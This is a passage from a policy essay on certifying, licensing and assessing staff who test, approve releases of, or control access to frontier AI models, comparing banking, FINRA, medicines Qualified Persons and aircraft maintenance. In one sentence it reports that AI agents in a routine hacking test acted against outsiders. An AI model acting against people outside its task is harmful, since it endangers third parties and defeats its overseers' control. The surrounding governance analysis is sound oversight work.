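Her written reasons for that vote were sound. She had noted that the tests covered only short conversations and had asked for close monitoring of long ones, and that monitoring is how the company spotted the problem. The assessors ask whether she should have insisted on more tests instead. Another approver had argued for that and lost the vote, and his dissent is in the file. The assessors conclude that a careful person could have taken either view on the available evidence.

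The file also shows that she received a 140-page report at 6 p.m. on the day before the second launch vote. She asked for a delay and got two days. For the fifth launch, she found the flaw planted in the practice safety argument before she read the real one.

The employer renews her certificate in full for 12 months. It also no longer holds votes within three working days of sending out the evidence, because the next approver might not ask for a delay. An assessor might have refused her based on results alone, or concluded from her voting record alone that she approved everything without question.

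### A refusal for an engineer

An engineer who controlled access to model weights dealt with 220 requests in a year. He refused five of the six fake ones. He granted one real request, from a contractor, without asking for the written reason that company policy required.

Three weeks later, a security officer asked to see the reason. The engineer wrote one, backdated it to the original approval and told her he had recorded it at the time. The system's edit history proved that he had not. The contractor had a legitimate purpose, and the weights never left the company.

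Granting the request carelessly would have called for training, perhaps with a three-month certificate, but falsifying the record is more serious. *Fitness and Propriety* advises that an unsuccessful attempt to deceive is unlikely to look better just because it did no harm. Colleagues cannot watch every request, so the company depends on people in the engineer's job to keep honest records. That weighs against the argument he could make that he panicked once in an otherwise good year.

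The employer refuses to renew his certification. It gives him notice, with reasons, that it is removing his power to grant access, moving him to work that does not involve the weights, and starting disciplinary proceedings. He can appeal to a director who had no part in the decision.

Suppose he resigns before the disciplinary hearing and applies to another developer. Under a rule like the one for banks, his old employer would have to disclose that it had found him unfit and set out the facts. If he had resigned on the day the security officer found the edit history, the employer would have no such finding to report. It would have to decide whether the history was good enough evidence to mention, and give him a chance to explain it.

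### The sentence the employer would sign

The tester's certificate could read:

> The company is satisfied, on the evidence in its assessment record of 15 January 2027, that the holder is fit and proper to decide whether its models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and whether the tests were good enough to determine this. This certificate covers no other hazard. It is valid from 1 February 2027 to 31 January 2028, unless the company withdraws it sooner.

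An employer that signs states that it has considered the evidence in the record and believes the holder is fit for this work. That statement would be false if the employer knew the holder had invented a result.

The certificate gives the employer's view of the employee's fitness and propriety on the day it is signed, and she could become unfit a week later. The employer does not claim that its models are safe, that her past findings were correct, that a regulator has checked her, that another company could safely hire her without its own assessment, or that no foreign government has approached her.

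The reference to a dated record comes from the Knight Capital case, where senior staff vouched for the firm's controls without knowing what the underlying reviews had left out. An investigator could later use the record to see what the person signing had looked at and what they had missed.

### A fixed year or a trigger

AI models can change considerably during a certificate's twelve-month term. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A tester whose certificate began on 1 September would still have had almost ten months left on it after both launches. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which would imply nearly a sixfold increase over the life of one certificate. Tests built around two-hour tasks in January might need tasks of almost twelve hours by the following January.

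A new model does not by itself make a tester incompetent, since her methods may work just as well on it. But the date of an annual assessment is unrelated to when her knowledge goes out of date. If the lapse were equally likely at any point in the year, it would go unexamined for six months on average.

An employer could instead reassess people when a specific event calls for it. The Banking Standards Board already recommends reassessment when serious new information emerges, such as a disciplinary finding or a corrected reference. For AI staff, the triggers might be as follows.

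| Event | People to reassess | Main question | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new class of hazard | Testers and approvers who will decide on it | Do they understand the hazard? | Before their first decision on it |
| An incident during a test or after release | People who made the relevant decisions | Were they careful, and were they candid afterwards? | One month |
| New access controls or wider powers | Engineers who control access | Can they use the new controls safely? | Before they use them |
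| An outside job offer, payment or threat | The person affected | Can the company manage the conflict or pressure? | One week |

The trigger for a new hazard works only if somebody notices it, and a tester who does not understand the hazard may miss it. The trigger should therefore depend on events that anyone can see, such as a decision to connect the model to laboratory equipment, or another developer's report of a dangerous ability in a similar model.

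A company could also avoid an incident review by calling the incident a minor fault. A fixed assessment date makes this harder because the certificate expires whatever the company calls the event. Annual assessment also catches gradual decline, such as an approver who reads a little less of each report. American nuclear weapons sites combine a yearly review with immediate removal from sensitive work when a concern arises.

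The best arrangement for AI staff is probably a yearly assessment, with short reassessments in between when specific events trigger them. Suppose that in one year, at the developer with 40 certified people, a new hazard affects six testers and nine approvers, an incident involves four people, and five others change their access or role. The developer would need 24 short reassessments on top of the 40 yearly ones, or 64 in all. Full assessments every three months would mean 160, and the assessors would probably start copying the previous quarter's answers.

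The FCA's lighter renewal would suit some of this work. If an engineer's powers and controls had not changed, the employer could sample his requests and ask for new declarations without reassessing his qualifications. The lighter renewal would rarely suit testers, because their methods need review every year even if their job description stays the same. In banking, HM Treasury intends to remove the yearly requirement from the statute, so Parliament may soon have no fixed interval to copy into an AI law.

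### What could make someone fail

Critics could fairly object that the assessment would become a formality. Managers dislike calling valued colleagues unfit, and a form with a box for each criterion is easy to fill in. An employer can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which facts would normally lead to a refusal to certify.

A tester should normally fail if she left attempts that showed a dangerous ability out of her report, or reported a token limit different from the one in the logs. An approver should fail if she voted without opening the evidence and then claimed to have read it, or if she concealed that she owned shares that could rise in value because of the launch. An engineer should fail if he falsified an access record, or if he granted several fake requests in each of two consecutive years despite receiving training in between.

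The number of launches someone delayed and the dissents they recorded should not be grounds for refusal. Neither should their failure to detect an AI system's ability, if they used reasonable methods and stated the limits of the test.

The number of refusals gives some indication of whether the employer takes the process seriously, but only after several years. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of assessments ought to end in refusal. With 40 independent assessments a year, even a rigorous employer would have about a 45 per cent chance of refusing nobody in the first year. The chance of refusing nobody in five years would be less than 2 per cent, so five years without a refusal would be suspicious.

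The employer would also have to count people who resigned or changed jobs before their assessment was complete. Otherwise it could keep its refusals at zero by reassigning anyone who was about to fail.

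## Professional licences for AI engineers

An employer that never refuses a certificate may be a poor judge of its own staff. In medicine, law and some branches of engineering, an outside body makes part of that judgement by issuing professional licences, which permit a person to practise with any employer. Several writers want similar licences for people who build AI.

### How a licence differs from a certificate

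| | Certificate | Professional licence |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | The employer | The state or a professional body |
| What it covers | A stated function at one firm | A field of practice, such as medicine |
| What happens when the person changes employer | The new employer must assess them again | The licence moves with them |
| Who can remove it | The employer | The body that issued it, usually after a hearing |
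| What it shows about a particular job | The employer currently thinks them fit for it | They once met a general standard, which may have little to do with it |

The last difference would have mattered to the tester whose manager gave her biology work when the company's virologist left. Her employer could limit her certificate to hacking tests, whereas a licence in AI engineering would probably have covered both subjects and stayed valid all year. Surgeons' licences are similarly broad, so hospitals themselves decide which operations each surgeon may perform.

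A licensing body has more power than an employer over a dishonest engineer. The engineer who backdated an access record lost his certificate, but his employer could not stop another developer from hiring him. A licensing body could shut him out of the whole industry. It would therefore owe him a fuller hearing, and would probably take months to reach a decision that his employer made in a day.

### Sharma's proposal

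The most detailed proposal comes from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she traces harmful AI to engineers who do not know how to build better systems, or whose employers tell them not to. She would make it illegal to build commercial AI products without a licence.

Under Sharma's proposal, a federal board would issue the licences and would first decide who counts as an AI engineer. Anyone who trains a model would count. Sharma lets the board decide whether compiling training data or testing a model would count too, because a definition written into law would be hard to change. People in research labs and open-source communities would not need a licence, just as a medical researcher in a laboratory is not practising medicine.

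Under the proposal in Sharma's *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), applicants would need a suitable education and would have to show competence. Sharma wants AI degrees to include compulsory courses in safety, security and ethics, which she says very few do now. She leaves the board to decide whether applicants should show competence through a degree, an examination or some years of work, and whether a licence should ever expire.

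Licensed engineers would have to follow detailed technical and ethical standards. One of Sharma's models for these standards is the American Psychiatric Association's manual for diagnosing mental disorders, which took thousands of experts six years to produce. Standards for testing AI models could hardly take that long to write, given how quickly the models improve. Sharma does expect engineers to update their standards faster than a government could, and she accepts that the first standards might rule out only the worst practices.

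Colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to the board. After an investigation, the board could fine her, order more training, limit her to certain work, or suspend or revoke her licence. Sharma admits that American medical boards, which work this way, are short of money and staff and tolerate bad doctors. She would fund the AI board generously, make its disciplinary process more open, and divide its seats equally between practising engineers and other members. She would also consider giving enforcement to a separate agency.

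Finally, people harmed by an AI system could sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had never dealt with her or her company. The company could not exclude this liability by contract. The court would judge her by what competent engineers customarily do, so she would be fairly safe if she had followed accepted practice. Sharma expects employers to pay for her malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, and to become more cautious as a result. This liability would cover the harm to strangers that the British significant-harm test leaves out.

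Sharma's main hope is that licensed engineers could refuse orders. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. She told Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, that a profession would let engineers dissent without resigning. She also said that a law requiring licences would not be enough, because professions develop when practitioners can meet and share what they know.

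### The proposal applied to the three jobs

The proposal fits release approvers better than it fits testers or the engineers who control access to model weights. Sharma draws on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at a Kansas City hotel, which killed 114 people. An engineer had approved a design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that the engineer whose seal approved the final design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise hold the person who gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

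An approver who could lose her career over a flaw in someone else's work would have a good reason to send back a 140-page report that arrived the evening before the vote. But it is unclear who would hold the seal when five people vote. If the chief executive makes the final decision and is not an engineer, the licensing board would have no licence to revoke.

Whether testers needed a licence would depend on how the board defined AI engineering. Engineers who control access to the model weights would probably not need one, because they do not build anything. The exemption for research labs is a bigger worry, because a frontier developer does most of its dangerous work before release and could describe all of it as research. An employee might then need no licence to let an unreleased model edit the company's own software.

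### Mittelstadt's suggestion and later ones

Licensing only the people who work on dangerous systems would be a smaller step. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) called it a "regulatory oddity" that governments license many professions but not the developers whose software partly replaces them. He suggested first licensing the developers of systems that carry elevated risk or serve the public sector, such as facial recognition for the police.

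Most of Mittelstadt's paper gives reasons to doubt that AI developers can become a profession like doctors. Developers work for companies with shareholders and have no equivalent of the patient, whose interests a doctor puts first. They may never learn what effect their decisions had. When something goes wrong, investigators can rarely trace it to a single person. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code of ethics made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour unless the organisation enforced it and made it part of its culture.

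His point about tracing blame applies less to the three jobs than to AI development in general, because each test finding, vote and grant of access can be traced to a named person. He also argues that employers will always constrain developers, so ethics must cover the business as well as the individual. That applies fully to the three jobs. A licence for a tester would do little if her company gave her only three days for testing and too little computing power.

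The law professor Bryan Choi has also considered holding software engineers to a professional standard in malpractice cases. According to Sharma, he doubts that this would suit AI engineers, because their field is too young to agree on standards. Sharma replies that the field needs a profession for this reason, since licensing would force it to produce standards.

Bellack (2026) argues in *AI-driven tech layoffs suck, but might lead to certification* that software engineers used to prove themselves on small jobs before anyone trusted them with large ones, but AI coding agents now do many of the small jobs. He compares the engineers of the future to architects, who design buildings without having laid a brick. American architects usually take more than ten years from starting university to get a licence, and they must pass a six-part examination.

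The comparison is helpful for testers and release approvers, who increasingly judge work that AI agents have done, but its timescale is unhelpful. Hardly anyone was running dangerous capability tests ten years ago, so a licence that took ten years to earn would exclude almost everyone who now knows how to run them.

### The examination that 81 people took

Programmers have already been able to become licensed engineers, but almost none have. Texas became the first American state to license software engineers in 1998. The Association for Computing Machinery, one of the largest professional societies in computing, opposed the idea. It thought licensing was "premature" and unlikely to make software better or more reliable, according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (Hadley, 2022).

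The ACM had also asked a task force led by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson to look at safety-critical software, where the case for licensing seemed strongest. The task force advised against licensing there too. One reason was that American engineers must normally pass a general examination before getting a licence, and it covers subjects such as thermodynamics that few programmers have studied.

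In 2013, the council that sets America's engineering examinations introduced one for software, but withdrew it after April 2019. Only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Hadley thinks there was little interest in licensing outside Texas, and that even Texas exempted many people and did little to enforce the rules. She concludes that the experience does not bode well for licensing AI developers.

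The low number of people who take a voluntary licensing examination is weak evidence against mandatory licensing. Few people will study for a licence they do not need, but they would have to take the examination if the law required one. The low numbers also do not show whether those who passed wrote safer software.

But a licence for testers could still have too few candidates. Suppose ten frontier developers each had 14 certified testers, as in the earlier example. The licence would have 140 candidates in its first year. If a fifth of the testers left and were replaced each year, it would then have 28 candidates a year, whose fees would hardly cover an examination that needs constant rewriting. Licensing every AI engineer would bring in far more candidates, but the examination would then also have to suit engineers whose work isn't safety-critical, such as those who build shopping recommendation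 systems.

American nuclear regulators show that a small licensing scheme can work if the state is determined to have one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators and tests them on the plant where they work. The licence lasts up to six years and ends when the operator stops working for the plant, so it resembles a certificate in some ways. An AI licence could likewise name a company and a type of test. This would be expensive per person, but a developer that can afford to train frontier models can presumably afford the fee.

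### Whether licensing raises quality

Estimates of how many Americans need a licence to do their job range from almost a quarter, according to Hadley, to nearly a third, according to Sharma. Economists have compared places with strict and lax rules, and most have found that strict rules raise prices without improving quality much.

A 2015 review of this research by the Obama White House covered 12 studies of quality, only two of which linked stricter licensing to better results. In the studies that found licensing raised prices, the increase was between 3 and 16 per cent.

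The economists Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle (2000) compared the dental records of new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different licensing rules for dentists. Recruits from states with stricter licensing did not have healthier teeth, but dentists in those states charged more. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in an online marketplace for home repairs. Where state rules were stricter, there was less competition and prices were higher, but customers were no more satisfied.

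The evidence on licensing is mixed. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and estimated that requiring midwives to have a licence reduced maternal deaths by about 7 per cent.

Research on licensing midwives may be a better guide to AI than research on licensing dentists. Many midwives had little training before the licensing laws, and their mistakes could kill. Most of the other research compares a strict licence with a less strict one, which shows little about the effect of introducing a field's first licence. It also relies on measures such as cavities and customer complaints, which cannot show whether licensing prevents rare disasters, and preventing those would be the reason for licensing AI testers. However, licensing authorities could test midwives on hygiene and other practices known to save lives, and nobody has a comparable list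 for AI testers.

Sharma dismisses much of the case against licensing as poorly grounded, and points out that even harsh critics accept licensing where customers cannot judge the quality of the work. That is a reasonable argument for it in some fields, but she offers no data of her own showing that licensing would improve AI.

Higher pay for licensed staff would hardly matter to a company that spends billions on computers, but a shortage of such staff could. If an excellent virologist had to spend a year qualifying before she could make the final decision on a finding about biological weapons, someone who knew less about viruses would make it in the meantime.

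### Voluntary credentials and the British assurance profession

Several AI qualifications already exist, but the law requires none of them. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered one in AI governance since 2024. ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, introduced one in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. In 2022, Hadley found that earlier courses in ethical AI from CertNexus and Udemy were short and apparently not much used.

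These credentials mainly cover laws, company procedures and audit methods. They could help a release approver, who has to know what a safety argument should contain, but they are poor evidence that a tester can draw out a model's full ability.

In September 2025, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, a longer-term plan for assurers, who measure and check whether other organisations' AI systems are trustworthy. The government said it would bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills assurers need, and set out what information companies should give them. A scheme to certify or register individual assurers could follow. The government also promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

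The plan is for outside assurers, not an AI company's own testers. But the two groups do similar work, so employers could use a good description of an assurer's skills to assess their testers. The same description could also apply to independent evaluators, whom the draft definition of certified jobs leaves out.

### How FINRA registers American brokers

American finance has a system that is part licence and part certificate. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by the industry, supervises brokerage firms and keeps a register of more than 600,000 individuals. It answers to the SEC, the government's financial markets regulator.

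Anyone aged 18 or over can take FINRA's introductory examination, but a person needs a firm to sponsor them before they can register. The firm must look into the applicant's character, reputation, qualifications and experience, and send FINRA a form covering their past jobs, criminal record, customer complaints and financial problems. The applicant must also pass an examination for the kind of work they will do.

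When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to report the departure and the reason to FINRA. The registration ends, so the next firm has to apply for a new one. Examination results normally stay valid for two years, or for up to five if the person keeps up with training. FINRA puts much of each broker's record on a public website.

Federal law automatically disqualifies some people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime in the past ten years or barred by a regulator. A firm that wants to employ such a person must ask for permission and usually has to supervise them closely. FINRA can also bar someone from every firm it oversees, which a British employer cannot do by refusing a certificate.

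Since January 2017, FINRA has required registration for people mainly responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm. This requirement covers more technical staff than the British function, which excludes the programmer who wrote the algorithm. The examination covers trading and its rules, and a candidate can pass it without being able to program. FINRA wanted to ensure that developers knew which rules their software could break. An AI version might test engineers who work with model weights on how insiders steal data, or testers on the limits of a benchmark, without examining everything they know.

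Researchers have also used FINRA's records to study how well registration works, with rather discouraging results. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) studied every American financial adviser registered between 2005 and 2015 and found that 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of that half found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser.

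Examinations, sponsorship and a public register therefore did not stop firms from hiring people they had good reason to avoid, although the firms could have found those reasons in the register. An AI company hiring from a rival would learn less from a reference, which depends on what one former employer chooses to disclose.

### The plan for an AI version of FINRA

In July 2026, FINRA became a popular template for regulating AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Companies would send it their most capable models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States.

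Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar body. According to the report, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and officials had not decided how to fund the regulator or what tests it would use.

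The plan seems to have gone no further. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that officials drafted an executive order to create a self-regulator for companies with the most advanced models, but that the order stalled. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies instead signed a voluntary accord, which Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed, among other things, to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and appoint a board committee to read the auditors' reports. The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

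Nothing in these plans suggests that the new body would register individuals. The Bloomberg report is about vetting models. Hassabis comes closest by including "vetting key personnel" in a list of good practices for developers, but his standards body would only encourage this. The proposals therefore copy how FINRA is funded and how it relates to government, but leave out its registration of individuals, which is the part most relevant to certifying staff.

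Adding a register would be easy in principle. The body could require developers to report who settles test findings, who controls access to the weights and who votes on releases, and to explain why any of these people left. If each of ten developers had 40 such people, the body would have 400 names to track.

Making the body independent would be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares industry funding to companies paying for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA has addressed this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board. But it has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold the majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026). *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation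 Must Not Replace…* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

Conflicts of interest would be a worse problem in AI because there are so few frontier developers. FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so a board member from one of them seldom has a stake in a particular broker's case. On an AI board, the industry members might come from the company that employed the tester whose case they were hearing, or from the rival that had just hired her.

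### A licence instead of a certificate

The best reason to replace certificates with licences is that a licensing body has no stake in a company's launch date. It could refuse a licence to someone the employer badly wanted to keep, and that refusal would apply everywhere. Engineers could also cite their own professional standard when refusing an order.

A licensing body knows little about what a person does from day to day. It would not notice that a tester had taken on work in biology, or that an approver had stopped reading the reports. A licence without a certificate would let AI companies leave somebody else to monitor their staff, which the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted to prevent in banks. This objection seems decisive for all three jobs, because the most worrying failures depend on how someone does the work at a particular company.

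### A licence as a condition of the certificate

British banking already combines an outside qualification with the employer's judgement for roles that the FCA lists as requiring qualifications. Under rules that took effect at the end of 2012, investment advisers also had to get a yearly statement from a professional body confirming that they had kept up their knowledge and followed its code of ethics. Aircraft maintenance similarly requires permission from both the state and the employer.

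This arrangement is sensible because an outside body can check general knowledge once, for people from every company, while the employer checks how each person does the job. It would prevent a company from certifying an unqualified friend of the chief executive, and would still let an employer refuse access to a well-qualified engineer it did not trust.

One objection to licensing AI testers is that no qualification worth requiring exists yet. A bad examination could be worse than none, because employers might accept a pass as proof of competence and stop checking the tester's work. It would also exclude people who learned on the job, as nearly all current testers did. A shortage of licensed testers might also lead companies to leave more of the testing to AI agents, which need no licence.

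These objections are stronger for some jobs than for others. Information security is an established field with examinations that employers already recognise, so the law could soon require engineers who control access to model weights to pass one. Testers would need a separate examination for each hazard and frequent retests. An examination could check whether release approvers understand a test report, but not whether they would vote against a launch that everyone else wanted.

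### Certificates first and a licence later

Andrew Tyrie argued that checks on bankers could not wait for banking to become a profession, and the same argument favours starting with certificates for AI staff. Employers could begin at once, and their assessments would show which mistakes testers make. After a few years, a professional body could use this experience to write an examination relevant to the work.

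However, if the licence has to wait for agreed standards, it might never arrive. Each company would develop its own idea of competence and treat its assessment records as trade secrets, so no common standard would emerge. Sharma would say that a young field needs institutions to create its standards, so the institutions should come first. This argument has some merit, since doctors began licensing one another before they had settled every question of treatment.

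A law could meet part of her objection by requiring developers to send a shared body anonymised accounts of failed assessments and of tests that a second team could not reproduce. It could also set a date, perhaps in five years, to decide whether testers should need a licence. In the meantime, a common register of refusals and departures would do more good than an examination, because it would stop an engineer found to have falsified records from hiding that finding from the next developer.

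## Personal sign-off in medicines and aircraft maintenance

Medicines and aircraft maintenance already combine an outside standard with a company's own decision, and apply both to the approval of a release. A named technical employee, usually well below the board, must sign before anyone uses the product. A bank's certificate for approving trading algorithms covers the person for a year, but these two industries also regulate what the person signs each time.

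### The Qualified Person

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a company that makes medicines in the EU to have at least one Qualified Person (QP), who certifies each batch before the company may sell it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, explains how QPs should do the job. Britain kept the role after leaving the EU.

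A QP must normally have completed a university course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, medicine, chemistry or biology. The course must cover twelve basic subjects, from organic chemistry to toxicology. A QP also needs two years' experience of testing medicines at authorised manufacturers, or less if the degree took longer. A company applying for permission to manufacture must give the regulator details of its QP, and the regulator must check them before agreeing, so the company's permission depends on the QP's qualifications.

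When European law first set these conditions in the 1970s, people already doing this work could continue without meeting them. An AI law could make the same exception, but the new rule would then not apply to current staff.

The European Parliament approved a replacement for the directive in November 2026, according to Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026). The European Medicines Agency's page *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation* describes a transition period lasting until 2028. A compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) keeps the QP's main duties and adds a requirement that both the company and the QP ensure her experience suits the types of product she certifies.

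### What the QP signs

The QP certifies that every stage of the batch's manufacture complied with good manufacturing practice and with the marketing authorisation, the permission to sell that medicine. She records this in a register that stays available to inspectors for at least five years.

No QP could watch every step, so the European Commission requires her to ensure only three points personally: that the company's permission allows the certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the register is complete. She can delegate another 21 points to trained staff or outside firms. These include whether the test results meet the specification, whether auditors have visited every site, and whether investigations into odd results have gone far enough to support certification. She remains responsible for all 21, and should have continuing assurance that she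 is right to rely on the systems behind them.

If several factories work on a batch, each factory's QP can confirm its own stage. The QPs must agree in writing who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of anything that goes wrong. The certifying QP should know about any outside audit findings critical to quality before signing.

The Qualified Person may still certify a batch after something unexpected happens in the factory, if the ingredients and the finished medicine meet their registered specifications. The company should investigate thoroughly, correct the cause and establish that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

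A batch of medicine stays in quarantine until the person responsible for certifying it signs. Physical barriers or computer controls prevent anyone from moving it into saleable stock before then, so a sales manager who wanted to release it early would have to bypass those controls as well as break the rule.

### Pressure and liability

The directive lets countries suspend a QP as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin against her for neglecting her duties. Under the Council of the EU's text, a suspension would apply to every manufacturing authorisation concerned. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can remove named people from a company's authorisation (MHRA, 2017). The Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2024* (2024) tells British QPs to make sure they have adequate professional indemnity insurance.

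The directive gives the QP less help against her employer. The company must enable her to do her job, for instance by providing the necessary facilities. It must also tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, so sacking a QP for refusing a batch would at least attract the regulator's attention. But the articles on QPs do not forbid the dismissal, and neither they nor Annex 16 stop a company with several QPs from taking the refused batch to another one. The directive even lets a holder of a manufacturing authorisation who has the qualifications act as his own QP.

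The British code, the Royal Society of Biology's *QP Code of Practice 2025* (2025), partly fills the gap. It gives QPs a professional duty to refuse to certify types of product that they lack the experience or knowledge to judge, so a QP can cite it when she turns down her manager. Under the code, she should also bring it to the attention of senior management, including the chief executive where practical, which makes it easier to cite later.

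Regulators can also hold the wrong person responsible. ECA Academy's *Is Senior Management really responsible for GMP?* observes that European authorities used to focus on QPs when quality failed, although many QPs are middle managers. Such a QP can refuse a batch but usually can't hire more laboratory staff. Later guidelines place ultimate responsibility for the quality system on senior management.

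### Two permissions in aircraft maintenance

After maintenance, a member of the certifying staff signs a certificate of release to service, and the aircraft can fly again. In most cases this person needs both a personal licence under Part-66 of the European aviation rules, which Britain kept, and an authorisation from their employer under Part-145, which covers maintenance companies.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) sets out the British version in *145.A.35 Certifying Staff and Support Staff*. An employer may generally authorise someone only for the categories of work and types of aircraft on their licence, and only while the licence remains valid. The authorisation must state its scope and limits, and the engineer must produce it within 24 hours if a CAA official asks.

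Under the CAA's compliance guidance, *AMC 145.A.35(a) Certifying staff and support staff*, an employer must assess whether even a licensed engineer is competent for the work it wants to authorise. For example, if an engineer joins an airline that flies a differently equipped version of the aircraft on her licence, the licence stays valid, but the airline has to train and assess her on the differences before she can sign off work. It should also check that she knows its procedures and has an appropriate attitude to safety. Tasks such as running an engine on the ground may need further training.

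A bank's certificate is like the employer's authorisation without the licence.

Certifying staff must also have at least six months of relevant maintenance experience in any two-year period. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has the same requirement. Certifying staff also need regular training in new technology, company procedures and human factors, meaning how things like tiredness and haste lead people to make mistakes.

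The rules on who grants the authorisation may be the most useful part for AI companies. The people in charge of compliance monitoring are responsible for granting it, not a manager whose job is to get the aircraft back on time, and they follow an assessment procedure that the CAA has approved. The CAA lets the employer judge each engineer, as the FCA does with bankers, but it has more control than the FCA over how the employer does so.

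### A lost windscreen and a false shelf life

On 10 June 1990 a windscreen blew out of a British Airways jet as it climbed out of Birmingham. The captain, who survived, hung halfway out of the aircraft while the crew held on to him and the co-pilot landed at Southampton.

Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that 84 of the 90 bolts holding the windscreen were too thin. A shift maintenance manager had fitted the windscreen himself on an understaffed night shift. He matched the new bolts by eye to the old ones, which were also the wrong type, without looking up the correct part. The airline had authorised him to certify his own work, and nobody else had to check it.

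The engineer was under pressure from short staffing and a job due by morning, though nobody ordered him to sign for bad work. Because he was certifying his own work, his signature did not add a second check. Requiring two permissions to sign would not have solved this, since he was experienced and his employer trusted him. The investigators recommended that the CAA reconsider self-certification for safety-critical tasks. If a release depends on how a test finding was settled, an AI developer should likewise require approval from someone other than the person who settled it.

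The failure in medicines began before any batch reached a Qualified Person (QP). MHRA's *Disgraced company director convicted of falsifying medicine quality data* describes the first successful British prosecution of a manufacturer for knowingly giving the regulator false data to get a marketing authorisation. Kamlesh Vaghjiani, a former director of Kappin Ltd, falsified data supporting a medicine's shelf life. He received concurrent suspended sentences of eight and seven months.

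The medicine treated an underactive thyroid. According to Chemist+Druggist's *‘Disgraced’ manufacturer fined for lying about thyroid drug shelf-life*, the regulator began investigating in 2008, after reports that the medicine did not stay stable for as long as the company had stated. Kappin continued to send false data during the investigation. Vaghjiani, its quality assurance manager when the investigation began, did not plead guilty until October 2023.

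The convictions were for false data, so the case shows how a QP can be deceived, not how QPs respond to pressure from a manager. A QP could have compared a new batch with the authorisation and honestly found nothing wrong, because the authorisation itself contained the false claim. Under Annex 16, she is expected to confirm that ongoing stability tests still support certification, but this would help only if nobody had falsified those too. A release approver at an AI company could be deceived in the same way. If someone pressures the testers, she may receive a reassuring report without feeling any pressure herself.

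### Why a new model is different from a batch

People take a QP's refusal seriously because she can usually show that she is right. Under the Council of the EU's text, the amount of active substance in a finished medicine should be within 5 per cent of the declared amount at the time of manufacture, unless the company can justify a wider margin. A 500-milligram tablet should therefore contain between 475 and 525 milligrams. If the laboratory measures 460, the sales director can't plausibly argue that this is enough.

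Certifying staff have a similar advantage, because the manufacturer's instructions specify which bolt to use. The shift manager's error was not checking those instructions.

Nobody has written a specification of this kind for a new AI model. A developer can set thresholds, but the result depends on the testers' methods, and thresholds cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. AISI's staff, who test models professionally, did not foresee that agents in a routine hacking test would act against outsiders.

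The QP also has an easier question to answer, which is whether each batch matches what the regulator approved. The regulator has already decided, after clinical trials, that the drug is safe enough to sell. Aviation also separates approving a design from signing for maintenance. An AI company's release approver for a new model has to make a decision much more like the regulator's.

Part of her job does still resemble the QP's. The table separates the two kinds of question she faces.

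| Question before release | How she can answer it |
|---|---|
| Are these the same weights that the testers examined? | Compare them with the test record |
| Are the filters and monitoring in the safety argument switched on? | Compare the settings with the argument |
| Did the testers use the token limits in the test plan? | Compare the logs with the plan |
| Does anyone understand the odd results? | Judge the explanations |
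| Could the model cause harm that nobody tested for? | Judge with little to go on |

The first three questions would have suited the deployment at Knight Capital, where one server out of eight had the wrong code. A company could answer them every time it changes a model's settings or offers it through a new service, and software could do most of the comparing. The last two need an experienced person with time to think. If one signature covers all five, the easy checks could make the hard judgements look more certain than they are.

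### What an AI company could copy

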